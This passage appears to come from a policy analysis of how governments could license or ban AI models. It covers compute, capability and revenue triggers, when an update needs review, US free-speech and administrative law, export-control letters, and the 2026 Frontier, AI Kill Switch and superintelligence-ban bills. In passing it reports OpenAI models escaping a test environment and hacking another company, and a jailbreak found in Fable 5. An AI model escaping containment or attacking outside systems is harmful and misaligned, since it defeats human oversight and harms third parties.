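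A trigger based on capability avoids this problem, but capability is harder to measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158, so it would be unclear whether a trigger at 155 covered the model. A general index is also a poor guide to a specific danger such as help with pathogens. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan replies that this measure doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

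Size is the easiest thing to check about a developer. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The National Law Review. A Michigan bill uses spending alone, not computation, and applies to anyone whose costs reached $100 million over the past year, with at least $5 million going to one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

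| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Roughly | Only with the developer's records | Efficient models and distilled ones |
| Capability | No | Yes, if they can test the model | Abilities the tests don't cover |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Yes | Often, from accounts | Dangerous models from small developers |

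The triggers work better together. The law could require large developers to test every new model for a short list of dangerous abilities, however much computation it used, and require approval only for models that exceed a published score. A low computation threshold could then cover smaller developers. This would still miss a small company that distilled a powerful model with little computation, so hosts would need a way to report unlisted models with surprising abilities.

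### When an update needs a new review

Anthropic released six versions of its Claude Opus model, from 4.5 to 5.5, in about a year, or roughly one every two months. A 30-day review of each version would take up about half the time until the next one. Chinese filings commonly take three to six months. If reviews took that long, users might get each model only after its developer had finished a better one.

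Reviewing only new generations of models would be faster, but it would depend on the names developers choose. A company could avoid review by calling a major advance version 5.6. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, which is the right idea if the regulator defines that phrase by test results.

A change of hash is a bad trigger for review. Some harmless changes alter the file, while some dangerous ones leave it untouched:

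| Change | New hash? | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Compression that leaves test results the same | Yes | Record the new hash |
| A stricter filter on requests | No, if the filter is separate | Allow at once and notify the regulator |
| Further training that adds skills | Yes | Short test before release, with a full review if dangerous abilities rise |
| New tools, or much more computation for each task | No | The same short test |
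| Publication of a hosted model's weights | No | Full review |

Officials have to compare each update with the version they last reviewed in full. If they compared it only with the previous update, a developer could make a large change in small steps and never trigger a review. Officials also have to allow for measurement error, because a model's score can vary between two runs of the same test.

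An AI regulator should let a developer fix a dangerous jailbreak immediately and test the repaired model afterwards. Telecom regulators had to waive their own rules in a similar way so that owners of barred devices could receive security updates. The AI regulator could limit this exception to changes that make the model refuse more, which would stop most developers from presenting an upgrade as a repair.

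Even a model that never changes needs periodic retesting, because users discover better ways to prompt it and cheaper computing lets attackers run it for longer. A regulator could require a new test every six months for models near the pass mark. A hosted model that failed would be fixed or withdrawn. If an open-weight model failed, the only possible response would be a warning, so testers have to anticipate improvements that nobody has made yet before the model is released.

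## What courts and proposed US laws require of each list

Even an agency with excellent tests needs legal authority to act on the results. US law is the most developed example, because the government has used both kinds of list against AI companies and judges have begun to review them. Legal analysis can predict which designs would survive in court but not which would make people safer, because judges ask whether officials had the power to act, followed the right procedure and gave adequate reasons.

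### Whether a model is speech

A developer who wanted to overturn a list would probably start with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's answers count as speech.

Source code, which programmers write and read, has the strongest claim to being speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The ruling left open the status of object code, the version that machines run, according to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication. It is also a weak precedent because the court later withdrew it to rehear the case. Other appeals courts have held that code can be speech but have let the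 government restrict what it does. One of them upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

Weights are numbers, and nobody reads them to learn another person's ideas. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a study of model licensing, Mark (2025) compares them to object code and expects courts to give them less protection as speech than training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff supervised the work, cautions on its website that the subject is outside their expertise and that the analysis is only a starting point. A second Lawfare article argues instead that large language models have a clear claim to be pure speech.

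Legal scholars also disagree about whether outputs are protected speech. Salib's *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues against Lamo and Calo, who attribute a model's outputs to its programmers, and Massaro and Norton, who think existing law leaves room for sufficiently complex AIs to have speech rights of their own. The free-speech argument is stronger for users and readers than for the model. People who publish text they made with a chatbot are still speaking, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. Banning a Chinese model because of its political answers would therefore be much harder to defend in court than banning it because it helps people build weapons.

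Courts apply strict scrutiny to a rule that restricts speech because of its content, so the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is narrowly tailored. They apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral rule, which must be substantially related to an important interest. A limit on a model's ability to break into computers looks content-neutral, but a limit on written instructions for making a pathogen is harder to describe that way.

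Mark thinks even the second limit could survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. A third Lawfare article also predicts that safety limits on weights and outputs will survive, often under intermediate scrutiny. This seems the better prediction for limits aimed at well-documented dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A judge would find it harder to accept a restriction based on a danger not yet demonstrated, such as a model escaping all human control.

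### Why licensing raises a special problem

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, and courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. One influential opinion in the case would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

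In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An order barring a developer from publishing its model's weights could become pointless in the same way once someone else posted them.

If publishing a model is speech, an allowlist is a prior restraint on every developer. Courts still allow licensing of speech under certain conditions, which they developed in cases about films, parades and adult businesses:

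- The law sets clear standards, so officials can't refuse anyone they dislike.
- Officials decide promptly.
- A refused applicant can quickly get a ruling from a judge.
- The government has to justify the refusal.

Courts require less of a permit rule that applies regardless of content and controls only the time, place or manner of speech, but officials still need standards that a judge can use to review their decisions.

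The government's duty to justify a refusal conflicts with the main attraction of an allowlist, which is that the developer has to prove the model is safe. If Norfield, the invented developer of the model Tern, submitted inconclusive test results, the agency might have to approve Tern or produce its own evidence of danger. A statute could reduce this problem by letting the agency refuse any model that fails a published test. An approval system with a public pass mark, a 30-day limit and a fast appeal would have a reasonable chance in court. The unpublished framework that US officials adopted in August 2026 would do badly in court if they made it compulsory, because developers don't know its standards and it has no known appeal process.

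Judges might also treat a ban on a named model as a prior restraint, because it stops future publication. But the government would have to defend only that ban, with evidence about that model.

### What Congress has to authorise

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Mark has no doubt that AI licensing is a major question and finds no agency with the power to impose it. The FDA can regulate AI in medical devices, for example, but it couldn't require approval for a general-purpose model like Tern.

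Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) agrees that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing without a plausible basis in statute. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary reviews, invoked no statute for them. Making the reviews voluntary therefore served a legal purpose as well as a political one, since the president couldn't have created a general licence alone.

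Officials have sometimes looked to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct supplies towards national defence. Its power to collect information might justify making cloud companies report large training runs. But the Act is a poor basis for blocking a release, because its purpose is to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market.

A general denylist also needs a new statute. The 2018 supply-chain act applies to federal purchases, and export law applies to foreigners, but neither lets officials ban a model for all Americans.

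Even with a statute, an agency would be slow to write its criteria through ordinary rulemaking. White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment 60 days and a second White House review another 90 days, or eight months in total, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. For a complex rule, the comment period alone can last 180 days. Congress can shorten this process, and the law already has exceptions for military matters, foreign affairs and emergencies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, aviation officials skipped public comment on a rule that took licences from pilots they considered security risks. A court accepted this even though they issued the rule in 2003, more than a year after the attacks.

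The agency would also have to support its criteria with evidence, or a judge could strike them down as "arbitrary and capricious". If the agency chose 10^26 operations as a threshold, developers could cite Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that no research ties that number to catastrophic risk. If Congress had written the number into the statute, developers couldn't challenge it this way, but the agency couldn't correct it without permission from Congress.

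### A licence requirement by private letter

The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence without writing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Exporters call this notice an "is-informed" letter. The company must then get a licence or stop the activity, and the public may never learn of the letter.

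Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued a public rule. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models, which the government hasn't published, was most likely based on the same act. Unlike earlier letters, which concerned particular customers, the directive covered every foreign national. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

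Such a letter works as an allowlist for one company. That company immediately needs authorization for its product, while its competitors can keep selling theirs without it. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary court review. A company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Anthropic would have had a respectable argument that the controls exceeded the government's powers, because the government's stated concern was hacking, which isn't obviously connected to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce lifted the controls before the dispute could set a useful precedent.

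Export law also can't stop an American from using a model in the United States. It has the least reach over open-weight models because it exempts published software.

A letter to a developer also creates work for the developer's customers. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to trace every tool that might send requests to a restricted model, including software that automatically switches to the newest model. Otherwise, a company could unintentionally give a foreign employee access.

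### What the government owes a banned or refused company

The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes someone's property. A company that already sells a model has customers and revenue to lose, while an applicant may have only a hope of approval unless the statute requires approval of every model that meets the criteria. Mark therefore wants the law to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model.

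The table gives the usual position under US law, which a statute can change:

| | Company whose model officials ban | Company whose application they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before the ban, or soon after it in an emergency | The company started the case, so it knows about it |
| Reasons | Enough detail to answer the accusation | A brief statement of the grounds |
| Evidence | The unclassified evidence, with a chance to reply | Mostly the company's own test results |
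| Who has to persuade | The government | The company, unless speech law reverses this |
| The model during the dispute | On sale until the ban takes effect | Off the market |
| A win in court | Can end the ban | Usually means that the agency must decide again |

The rule on evidence comes partly from *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). The president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to answer it. The same court upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic partly because Anthropic had received notice and a fair chance to respond.

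A refused applicant gains less from winning in court. Hikvision successfully challenged the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure but still couldn't get new cameras authorised. An applicant is even worse off if officials never answer, because there is no decision to appeal. Judges can order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, but the model may be obsolete by then. An allowlist statute should therefore treat silence after a fixed period as a refusal, so that the developer can appeal.

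Once officials approve a model, its developer has more protection than it had as an applicant. An agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before withdrawing the licence, though it can act sooner when public safety requires it. A statute for AI models should clearly define when that exception applies, or officials could lose weeks when a tester finds a serious flaw in an approved model.

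### The bills of 2026

None of the three main bills would require government approval for every AI model before release, though one would pause advanced development until a review process exists.

| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of list | Denylist with temporary entries | Denylist based on incidents | Permanent category ban, plus a pause that could lead to an allowlist |
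| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or loss of control | Broadly human-level ability, or the ability to disempower humanity |
| Default rule | Legal until Commerce issues an order | Legal, but large providers must be able to shut their models down | Superintelligence illegal; advanced development halted until an agency sets rules |
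| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A new cabinet-level agency |
| Deadlines | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | Five days to answer a company's petition; orders have no end date | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal district court | Petition to the Secretary; review by a federal appeals court | None in the sponsors' summary |
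| Status | Introduced July 23; sent to two House committees | Introduced July 23 | Announced September 3; not law as of early December |

### The Frontier Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the group behind the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's committee referrals.

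The bill would license auditors instead of models. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a comparison close to the one in the earlier formula. An auditor who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

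The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), then sets out how Commerce could restrict a model:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. Commerce must share the information it relied on, show that the evidence is adequate and decide within 30 days.
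3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in court. It can also ask Commerce to lift the order at any time, and Commerce has 14 days to answer.

The bill would require every order to state what would end it, information Anthropic lacked in June. But before a final order, judges could hear only claims that the act or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A developer with any other complaint might wait 45 days, longer than the entire 18-day suspension of Fable 5. If publishing a model is speech, this delay is probably the bill's weakest point.

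An order banning Tern would by default also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of it, as well as later models trained substantially on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly act with them, so a stranger who had already downloaded Tern could probably go on fine-tuning it.

The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from using any other authority to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems designed to prevent another June directive. An official could still try to use export law by citing a different danger, such as a foreign military's access to the model.

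A more serious defect is the threshold of 10^26 operations, which Commerce could raise but not lower, even as training became more efficient. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the company's Claude models from that year fall below it. The bill would not cover those models even if they proved dangerous.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as a way to slow or stop AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned the company running them at least $500 million in the previous year.

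The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would allow the Secretary to issue an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred outside structured testing. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would probably not have qualified. Lawyers could argue either way about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked another company, because it began inside the test and ended outside it.

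A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the petition would fail automatically. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. Developers would get to a judge faster than under the Frontier Act, but the order would never expire.

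The bill covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes weights may be exempt. If officials applied the shutdown requirement to published weights, it would in effect ban them, because no developer could comply.

### Bans on superintelligence, and other bills

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would set prison terms of up to 20 years for people who violate its ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would pause advanced AI development, which amounts to an empty allowlist. The pause would end only when a new agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

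The sponsors' definition of superintelligence includes a system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That may cover products already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so the sponsors would need a much more exact test for prison sentences to reliably survive a court challenge.

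Also on September 3, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, so it would create neither an allowlist nor a denylist. An older Senate bill, Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. LegisLetter (2025) puts the bill's minimum fine at $1 million for each day of a violation.

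The Center for American Progress calls the Frontier and Kill Switch bills early attempts, and wants Congress to consider a power to override the executive branch's restrictions on a model. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
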